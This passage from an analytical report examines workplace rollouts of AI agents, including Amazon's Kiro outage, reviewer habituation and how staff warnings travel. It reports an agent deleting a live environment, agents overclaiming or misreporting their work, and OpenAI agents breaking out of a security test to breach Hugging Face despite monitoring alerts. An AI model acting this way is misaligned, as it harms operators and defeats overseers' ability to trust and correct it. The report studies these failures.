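An Amazon spokesperson told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools", and said the company doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. But one employee said the template for promotion documents now asks how the candidate has used AI. So using AI may be compulsory in practice for some engineers, even if Amazon has no formal rule.

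The target covered AI tools in general, not only Kiro. An engineer would have counted toward it by asking a chatbot to explain a line of code or by letting an agent rebuild a live service. Managers therefore couldn't tell from the adoption figure how much power engineers were giving to agents.

### Thirteen hours in December

The outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. Four people familiar with the incident told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service runs on. Engineers often repair a test copy that nobody depends on this way, but doing it to a live service can leave customers waiting until the rebuild is finished.

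Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. An agent could therefore delete anything its engineer could. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but in this case they didn't.

Amazon's staff must have learned of the fault quickly, and the company posted an internal postmortem. The public heard about the fault two months later. TechTarget dates the newspaper's story to 19 February 2026 and Amazon's published reply to the next day. In the table, Amazon's side combines that reply with the company's statements to the newspaper.

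| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| What the agent did | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | The published reply doesn't mention this |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operators | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
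| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | By default, Kiro asks its user for authorization before acting |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" | "User error, not AI error" |

The two sides also disagreed about an earlier incident. Three employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company acknowledged the event and denied only that it had affected AWS.

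The accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Amazon emphasizes the engineer's permissions, while the newspaper's sources emphasize what the agent did with them and the lack of a second check. The engineer's account had permission to delete a live environment, and Kiro received the same permission. Kiro then chose to delete the environment, and nobody could step in before it acted. Changing any of these conditions would probably have prevented the outage.

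Amazon argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". An engineer with the same excessive permissions could have caused the outage, but that doesn't show it was equally likely without an agent. Engineers can have excessive permissions for years without doing any damage, because deleting a live service seldom seems a sensible way to fix a small problem. If an agent is more likely to try it, the same permissions become much more dangerous.

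Someone at Amazon decided that agents would inherit their operators' permissions. Amazon could instead have let agents read a live system's settings and propose changes, but not delete anything. In a rollout, managers also decide whether a second person must approve a change and how quickly engineers should start using agents on live systems. A mistake in any of these decisions can be a human error without being the fault of the engineer using the agent.

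Kiro requests authorization before it acts, but users can change this safeguard. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer in December had switched off the requests or had approved the deletion without realizing what it would do. A stricter default could prevent the first mistake but not the second, which depends on how well people check an agent's work.

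At Veterans Affairs, hundreds of clinicians made the same "human error" on one screen, which suggested that the screen's design was at fault. By Amazon's account, the December outage involved only one engineer, so there is no similar pattern to count. But Amazon also blamed the earlier incident on user error. It responded to the December outage with a rule for everyone who needs access to live systems, so it must have thought other engineers could make the same mistake.

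There is no evidence that the adoption target caused the outage. The engineers may have used Kiro simply because they thought it would be quick. Ordinary automation can also do more damage than an AI agent if it runs something more important. The Kiro incident was small compared with the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

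Amazon also said it had not seen compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. It repeated this in March but gave no data that others could check, as The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out. Even if Amazon is right about the risk of each change, outages could increase if teams make more changes. If one change in 5,000 causes an outage, whether a person or an agent makes it, a team that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 will go from about one outage every five months to three. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents, the number of changes and the damage each incident did.

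### Four retail outages in one week

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site that week.

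Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March for a review. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes his leaked briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each one affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

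That admission came less than four months after Treadwell recommended Kiro to the whole company. He may not have known about the gaps in November, and nobody can write good rules for a new tool before anyone has used it. But Amazon could have kept agents away from important live systems until it had those rules.

Somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg credits the *Financial Times* with discovering this, while The HR Digest credits CNBC, which also obtained internal documents. Neither account explains who removed the reference or why. It may have been the mum effect, with someone softening criticism of a tool that senior executives were promoting. Or someone may have checked the incidents and found that the reference overstated AI's role.

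Amazon's published reply partly supports the second explanation. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say which incident this was, so it may not have been the six-hour outage. Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims. The March outages are therefore poor evidence that AI-written code is bringing down Amazon's site.

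But Amazon's reply doesn't fully answer the leaked note, because it covered the outages of a single week and the note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to only one incident in March and still have contributed to several earlier ones.

Amazon also called the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when an AI tool gave the engineer the wrong advice. An engineer who had opened the wiki page might have noticed that it was old, although many people follow outdated instructions without using AI. Amazon was more candid in its next point, which still blamed a user error by an engineering team but accepted that the company's own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

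In December, an agent acted on a live system. In March, a person carried out the change on an AI tool's advice, so requiring a human to carry out each change would not have prevented that incident.

### What staff objected to, and when

Some Amazon employees wanted a different company's AI tool, some thought Amazon's tools did poor work, and some thought they were dangerous to use on live systems. Press accounts often treat these complaints as a single protest.

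The largest documented protest was over which coding tool employees could use. Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees* reports that roughly 1,500 employees endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Engineers needed formal approval to use it for live products. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, they argued that the restrictions disrupted their work and slowed development. Some also found it awkward to sell Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers when they couldn't freely use it themselves.

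None of these objections was a warning about outages. Business Insider reported the protest in February 2026, after the December incident, but nothing connects the two. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so Claude Code, with the same permissions and lack of review, could presumably have deleted the same environment.

Amazon said roughly 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Many of the people who wanted Claude Code were probably among them, so the figure can't show how many would have preferred another tool.

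Amazon gave way in May 2026 and opened access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as Tangermann describes in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. The staff objections had reached someone with the power to act. It probably helped that 1,500 people had objected and that the remedy was easy, since Amazon only had to permit a product it was already selling.

It is harder to tell when employees first had doubts about quality. Bansal interviewed more than half a dozen current and former employees for an article published on 11 March, after both the December and March outages. A developer whom the article calls Dina said that Kiro often produced flawed code that she then had to fix or discard. Lisa, a supply chain engineer, found AI helpful in about one attempt in three. These employees may have complained to their managers much earlier, but no published record shows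 it.

Another engineer, Denny, described a teammate who announced that an AI agent had saved about a week of work on a new feature. When Denny looked at the code review, colleagues had left dozens of comments about basic problems. The reviewers caught the faults before the code caused trouble, but a manager who heard only the announcement would not have known about the time they spent.

Amazon replied that the vast majority of its teams say they get a lot of value from AI tools. A handful of interviews in a corporate workforce of about 350,000 can't disprove that, and people who contact a newspaper are likely to be unhappier than average. Amazon gathers its own evidence partly through daily questions to staff. A former product manager said these were increasingly about how often people used AI and whether they considered themselves power users. Employees who have just read about layoffs might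 not answer frankly.

The published warnings about safety all came after an outage. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the incidents were "small but entirely foreseeable", though they may have seemed foreseeable only in hindsight. After reports of the first outages, an engineer called Sarah told Bansal that if Amazon kept pushing people to use AI for everything, "you're going to get more errors like that".

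The public record doesn't support the conclusion that Amazon's leaders ignored safety warnings from their staff about Kiro. Nobody has published a message from before December in which an employee warned that an agent could delete a live service, though such warnings could exist in Amazon's private messages and tickets. In Canada, by contrast, auditors found formal written warnings dated before Phoenix went live.

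Amazon had an earlier incident with Q Developer, in which, according to the *Financial Times*, the engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval. If it happened outside AWS, as Amazon maintains, the engineers who ran Cost Explorer may not have learned from it. A company-wide rule requiring that approval might have prevented the Cost Explorer incident.

More than 1,200 employees signed a separate open letter from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice to protest against an "aggressive rollout" of AI, mainly because of its effects on the climate, jobs and surveillance. The letter doesn't discuss outages, but it does call for groups of non-managers with a say in "how or if AI should be used" in their parts of the company. Employees could have raised concerns about an agent's permissions in such a group.

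Adopting Claude Code would satisfy many of the 1,500 and might reduce some of the complaints about quality, but Amazon would still have to decide what an agent may delete. A manager who lumps these complaints together could mistakenly expect Claude Code to resolve all of them.

### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and required a second engineer to review access to live systems. The *Financial Times* reported that a second approval was already normal, so Amazon had probably lacked a way to enforce it. An engineer with broad permissions could let an agent make changes without anyone else knowing.

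The new rule's scope is unclear. The Stack asked whether Amazon meant production access for an agent. Reviewing access is also weaker than reviewing changes. If a colleague agrees on Monday that an agent may work on a service, the agent could delete it on Thursday, and the colleague might not see that decision. Requiring approval for deletions would address this more directly.

Reports of controls on the retail side rest mostly on leaked documents. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in his briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) put this in its headline. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon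 never adopted, or the Financial Times may have misread a narrower one, but it is impossible to tell without the full note.

Internal documents also described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers, including ordering and payments. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the reset was meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards. It seems to have applied to changes in general, whether a person or AI wrote the code, which would be consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

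Friction means deliberately slowing people down, but Dina had said management's message was that speed was "the number one priority". The reset suggests Amazon's leaders thought changes to these systems had been going through too easily. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg something similar. He objected to "speed for its own sake or using AI for the sake of using AI", though not to using AI in general.

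Amazon had cut 30,000 corporate jobs in about four months, and Last Week in AWS, a critical commentary on Amazon's cloud business, pointed out that the new peer reviews needed the kind of staff the company was laying off. Engineers had told the *Financial Times* that the job cuts had left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. If reviewers have less time and more code to read, some will approve changes they haven't properly checked.

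Amazon was slower to change how it measured adoption. Its AI leaderboard, which employees had gamed, tracked use of Kiro and other tools and awarded badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon had closed the leaderboard by early June 2026 and said it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

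*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shares the memo that explained October's revised guidelines to engineers. The memo calls measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm if managers use them as targets. Its examples of harm are higher costs and more complicated software, and don't include outages. The memo also defends the measures, because Amazon has found that they correlate well with the results it cares about and expects this to continue for some time.

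That correlation may be real, but it doesn't prove that more AI use causes better results, because Amazon's strongest teams may have adopted AI first. A team could also produce more software all year and still cause one very expensive outage, which would barely change an average.

Amazon is giving its agents more independence. In August it released Kiro Crew, open-source software for running several Kiro agents at once. Agents can use it to investigate incidents or move systems "without active supervision", according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, reports that engineers on the Kiro team itself are shifting their attention toward planning and design before the agents start. An engineer with 50 agents can't watch each one decide how to fix a problem, so the engineer has to set permissions beforehand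 that rule out the worst decisions.

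## What staff can and cannot see when the software is an agent

An engineer who sets permissions for 50 agents in advance won't see most of what they do. In the older cases, somebody close to the work could usually see the fault or its results. Canada's federal employees saw the wrong amount in their bank accounts, and patients in Spokane asked about scans nobody had scheduled. Even where the fault was hidden, as with Spokane's lost orders, it stayed the same until someone changed the software.

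Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where people have good tools for comparing versions of their work and routinely check it. Staff in a pay office or a hospital might find an agent's mistakes harder to see.

### A fault that may not happen twice

An agent can complete a task correctly once and fail at the same task later. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on the same 50 tasks under the same conditions. Depending on the model, results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet model completed 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 all five times. The rates of variation are rough, since Sonnet's was 46% on the smaller set and 25% on the larger one.

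*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of this variation: chance, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change between runs. A user can write clearer instructions but has little control over the other two.

Suppose an agent puts the wrong discount on one invoice in five. An employee reports an error, and the support desk repeats the request three times. There is a 51% chance that all three invoices will be correct (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they are, the desk may well close the ticket, as Spokane's service desk did with more predictable software.

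The employee may never report the fault, because it is quicker to repeat the request until the invoice is right. Like Ines's repeated scanning, this workaround hides the fault. Each repeated request also adds to the usage count, so the dashboard shows more adoption.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing agents repeatedly and reporting how complete the record of each run is. A complete record would let the support desk see what happened the first time instead of trying to reproduce it.

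### Approving actions unread

Agents also act faster and in more places than one person can follow. Kiro deleted Amazon's live environment before anyone could step in. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to.

Many agents can ask for permission before they act, but this can prevent a mistake only if the user reads the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code. Reviewing the code afterwards is no substitute for reading the request,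 because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

Those figures are self-reported and come from volunteers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

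People may be more careful in their own work than the testers were, since the testers had no data of their own to lose and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in normal use, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is a better clue to how careful they are. A person can judge a plan because it describes what the agent is going to do, while a permission request may show only a line of code.

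*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, it might give a script's name but not show what the script would do. An employer who blamed the users in those 31 cases would be making much the same mistake as VA's deputy secretary made about the lost orders.

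Managers could also misread the approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. So a high approval rate is weak evidence that staff think an agent is reliable.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but higher stakes didn't seem to make developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve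 more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Some unread approvals have a more favorable interpretation. A study of Claude Code covered in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. That may well be better supervision than clicking through hundreds of requests, but someone has to be watching at the right moment, which is difficult with four sessions open.

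### Reviewing finished work

An employer can instead have someone check the finished work before it takes effect. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months.

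Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, though they didn't measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so some of the extra approvals were probably deserved, and better code would also need fewer comments. Reviewers were still selective at the end, approving fewer than half of the changes on a given review.

Reviewers may also check less carefully if they don't feel responsible for the result. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 HR and finance managers 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool the managers had used, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee had. On average, the label made no detectable difference.

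But the label did matter to managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, about 23% of those surveyed. In this group, labeling the AI an employee instead of a tool reduced accuracy by about 16%, from a score of 0.44. The score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their flags that were correct. These managers were also more likely to request another review. Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that they seemed to feel "it's already not my job". This result comes from one subgroup, so it needs repeating before an employer relies on it.

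In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass mentions an organization where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. They blame the agent, much as people blame the employee when they call a problem user error. In both cases, nobody asks who decided what the agent could do or how much time people would have to check it.

### An invented reviewer before and after an adoption target

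Marta, an invented reviewer at an insurance company, spends four hours a day checking an agent's proposed changes to customers' policies. She receives 40 a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days, and has six minutes for each. Suppose 5% of the changes are faulty and she catches 60% of the faults. The company then sets an adoption target, and other teams send the agent twice as much work. Marta's hours stay the same, so she has three minutes per change.

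| Per month | Before | After, if she catches 60% | After, if she catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Faulty changes | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Faults caught | 24 | 48 | 32 |
| Faults missed | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Faults caught per 100 changes | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If Marta were as accurate in three minutes as in six, she would miss twice as many faults because the volume doubles. If her catch rate fell to 40%, she would miss three times as many. That drop in catch rate is proportionally smaller than the one Anthropic's testers showed over a long session.

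Marta's manager, however, sees that output has doubled and that Marta now finds two faults per 100 changes instead of three, which raises the approval rate from 97% to 98%. The agent appears to have improved. Yu and colleagues' data are hard to interpret for the same reason, because reviewers approve more and object less both when the work gets better and when they check it less.

If Marta gave 40 changes a day her full attention and passed the other 40 unread, she would catch 24 faults a month and miss 56. Skimming all 80 is therefore better as long as she still catches more than 30% of the faults. The agent might also improve. If its fault rate halved, there would be 40 faulty changes a month, as before, but at a 40% catch rate she would miss 24 of them instead of 16.

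To find out which of these is happening, the company needs to know what faults Marta missed. A colleague could recheck a random sample of the changes she approved. The company could also plant a few known faults, as Anthropic did, although Marta might reasonably resent it.

### The agent's account of its own work

People who can't watch an agent work often rely on its report of what it did. Older software could also mislead people. For example, Spokane's health record system showed lost orders as successful. But an agent writes a new report for each job, and that report can be fluent and specific yet wrong in a different way each time.

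Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. Each set was small enough for every model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, because it either claimed a full review (52.8%) or didn't disclose the gap (27.5%).

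The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Newer models may report more accurately, but a manager can't tell from the report alone whether it is accurate.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real work instead of set tasks. Of 435 reports sampled from developers' conversations with coding agents, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true. In a separate set of cases, where the agent admitted a problem with its report after a user challenged it, the most common problem was overstated success.

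In one of those cases, an agent reported that it had fixed a database. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only after the user objected that its code was discarding every instruction meant to set up the database. Restarting a server is a quick test, but if an agent reports that it has checked 300 contracts for a missing clause, the only sure test is to read the contracts, which is the work the employer bought the agent to avoid.

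Reports can also leave out things the agent found. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI reader could answer questions about 37 programming tasks. The reader answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7% from the full records of their work. In one task, the agent had identified a risk that some users who changed their password would get a server error on another device instead of a normal logout, but its reports didn't convey this.

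The agents answered 93.6% of the same questions correctly when asked directly, so the information was available to a supervisor who knew what to ask. The effect on the supervisor is much like the mum effect, although no employee has softened any news.

### Staff who no longer do the task

Ines could spot the wrong stock figure because she knew what a carton of seed trays was. If an agent takes over a task, the people who used to do it may gradually lose that kind of knowledge, and new staff may never gain it. Some of Zeta's newer support staff had the same problem when Lotus Notes failed.

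Some developers already guard against losing their skills. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, though this doesn't show how much skill they would lose otherwise. An adoption target could discourage the habit, since time spent working by hand counts against them.

The survey gives stronger evidence that even people who still have the skill find agents' work hard to judge. Of the developers surveyed, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. Reviewers have to work out why each part of a program is there, which they would have learned by writing it themselves.

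People may also fail to notice that their judgment has weakened. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. They also cite a finding that knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Neither result shows that a skill has declined over time, and people may be saving their effort for tasks the AI does badly. But an employee who feels sure of the output has no reason to report a fault.

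The effect on a rollout would probably appear slowly. In the first year, the agent's reviewers have done the task themselves for a decade. They may catch most of its mistakes, and their managers may conclude that human review works. Five years later, the reviewers could be people who have only ever approved the agent's work.

### Logs, and who reads them

The strongest reason for optimism is that agents can leave much better records than people do. The workarounds at NASA and in the hospitals with barcode scanners left little trace in the official records. A log can list every file an agent opened, every command it ran and every result it got back. Smyth and colleagues could tell that agents had skipped files because the logs contained nothing from those files.

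With such logs, a leader could discover some faults without staff having to report them and risk being called troublemakers, and without managers softening the message. Leaders of the older rollouts had nothing comparable.

Software can also do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built an automated detector that compares the claims in an agent's report with the log. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing accurate and inaccurate reports. The same AI model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for false claims. Anthropic's automated check, which runs before an action takes place, worked as well at the end of a long session as at the start. On this evidence, an employer who could have only one safeguard against dangerous commands should choose an automated check over a tired employee.

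But somebody has to keep the logs, arrange the checks and act on the results. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing agents' actions. MedTech's headquarters changed its quota without first reading the queries it had stored. Reading more of the record also takes time. In Xu and colleagues' study, everything shown in the terminal was about four times as long as the agents' reports. An AI reader could answer 73.6% of the questions from the terminal text, compared with 52.0% from the reports, but this was still well short of what it could answer from the full record.

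Leaders may assume that someone is checking when nobody is. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) covers a survey by TRADESAFE, a safety equipment supplier, of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries. In the survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, but only 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals agreed. Frontline workers see less of how these documents are produced, so they may not know about reviews that do happen. The low figure for safety professionals is harder to explain, because they would be likely to carry out such reviews.

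A more basic limit is that logs record what an agent did but not whether it should have done it. Suppose Marta knows that the insurer changed its flood rules last week, but the agent used the old ones. The log would show the agent opening a real document, applying the rule correctly and reporting this truthfully. An automated check would find nothing wrong unless someone had added the new rules to it. Similarly, in one of Amazon's March incidents, an AI tool based its advice on an outdated internal wiki.

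An agent can also do more than its user asked while staying within its permissions, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described. A search of the logs for forbidden actions would miss this, and only someone who knew what the user wanted could recognize it. An auditor also cannot check each run against one correct sequence of steps, as they could with a payroll calculation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that variation in agents' sequences of actions complicates compliance auditing.

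Logs are a good substitute for staff reports when an agent claims work it hasn't done or takes an action it shouldn't, but not when its output is wrong for the customer, patient or colleague who receives it.

### Early signs at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a fault can go unaddressed even when both staff and monitoring software have detected it. During OpenAI's security testing, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had mandated that employees use these agents.

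Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarizes OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the agents. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents doing things they weren't allowed to do.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public therefore first heard of the problem from Hugging Face, the company attacked, about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs.

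OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but added that it was judging in hindsight. That qualification is fair because agents in a security test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so staff can easily mistake unusual activity for part of the test. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen a month before.

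## Ways for a staff warning to reach someone who can stop a rollout

OpenAI's monitoring tool alerted people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they chose to let it continue. In most workplaces, a warning about an AI agent has to pass through more steps to reach someone who can stop a rollout. An employee who notices a fault can tell a manager, file a ticket, mention it in a staff survey, report it to a safety team or go to a regulator. Researchers have rarely compared how well these channels work. All of them depend on employees being willing to speak up, and AI gives employees some new reasons to stay silent.

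### Why staff keep quiet about AI

To report a fault in an agent's work, an employee usually has to admit to using the agent. In one experiment by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker, described by Tangermann (2026) in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but weren't judging the quality of the work. They trusted the employee 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI, but only 24% of the time if the employee had used it.

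Five of the six studies were economic games in which trusting someone affected how much real money the participant earned. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students. Participants in the games had little other information, so the gap is probably smaller between a manager and an employee who have worked together for years.

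Press accounts differ on whether employees who use AI are trusted less when their employer encourages it. Tangermann writes that they are. בליזובסקי (2026), in *שימוש בבינה מלאכותית בעבודה פוגע באמון של המנהלים בעובדים*, reports that the loss of trust persisted where the employer merely allowed AI, but was not statistically significant where the employer explicitly encouraged it. The effect could still exist there but be too small for the study to detect. If encouragement does reduce the loss of trust, a mandate might make faults easier to report, because nobody has to admit to using a tool that everyone must use. Employees would then have the most to lose by admitting they use AI where the employer permits it but says little else about it.

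The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all 13, trust also fell when people disclosed that they had used AI. These people included an instructor who graded with it and a job applicant who wrote a cover letter with it.

Some employees seem to have noticed that honesty about AI can hurt them. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) describes younger staff who conceal their AI use because they fear for their jobs. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees who exaggerate how much AI has helped them. A leader who asks how a rollout is going could therefore hear some employees understate their use of AI and others overstate its benefits. The leader may also be inclined to believe the exaggerations, because executives are twice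 as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI, according to *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026).

If an agent might replace a whole team, everyone on the team benefits when the agent's faults become known. But the person who reports them may look like an opponent of the rollout just when managers are deciding whom to keep, so each employee would prefer that someone else do it. Anonymous channels and unions could help by spreading or removing this risk.

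### Surveys and AI interviewers

A company can ask all staff for concerns regularly instead of waiting for someone to volunteer a warning. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose a randomized trial of this approach with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy consulting firm. One group would have no structured way to raise ideas or concerns, another would have surveys and a human coach, and a third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The trial would track the consultants' performance for three to six months.

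The paper is a research proposal and has no results yet. Tamme and Levin expect that an AI interviewer might be better than a person at collecting and sorting suggestions, but worse at making people feel heard. They plan to count how many suggestions each consultant makes and how many the firm carries out. They would also measure well-being and compare performance ratings.

Even if the trial went perfectly, it would provide little evidence about safety warnings. It would classify each suggestion as an idea for improvement or a concern about a problem, putting warnings about a dangerous agent in the same group as complaints about long meetings. Tamme and Levin have no measure of whether a serious warning reached someone who could act on it, or how long that took. Serious warnings are also rare, so a channel could produce hundreds of useful suggestions and still fail to pass on a serious warning.

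The firm's existing weekly survey shows how little a routine survey may collect. In Central Europe its response rate was 60% in 2025, and only about 19% of surveys in a sample month contained a written comment. About 250 surveys are active in a normal week, so around 48 would contain a comment, from a group of 1,200 to 1,500 consultants. The other answers are ratings on a four-point scale. A low rating for "workload" might prompt a manager to ask questions, but nobody could tell from it that an agent had put the wrong figures in a client's report.

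The researchers also need a persistent identifier for each consultant, to link what consultants say to their performance ratings. This is reasonable for research, but employees who knew that their employer's everyday channel worked the same way might leave out anything that could hurt their ratings. An employer would have to keep the two kinds of record separate and convince staff that it had, which Amazon had trouble doing with its token counts.

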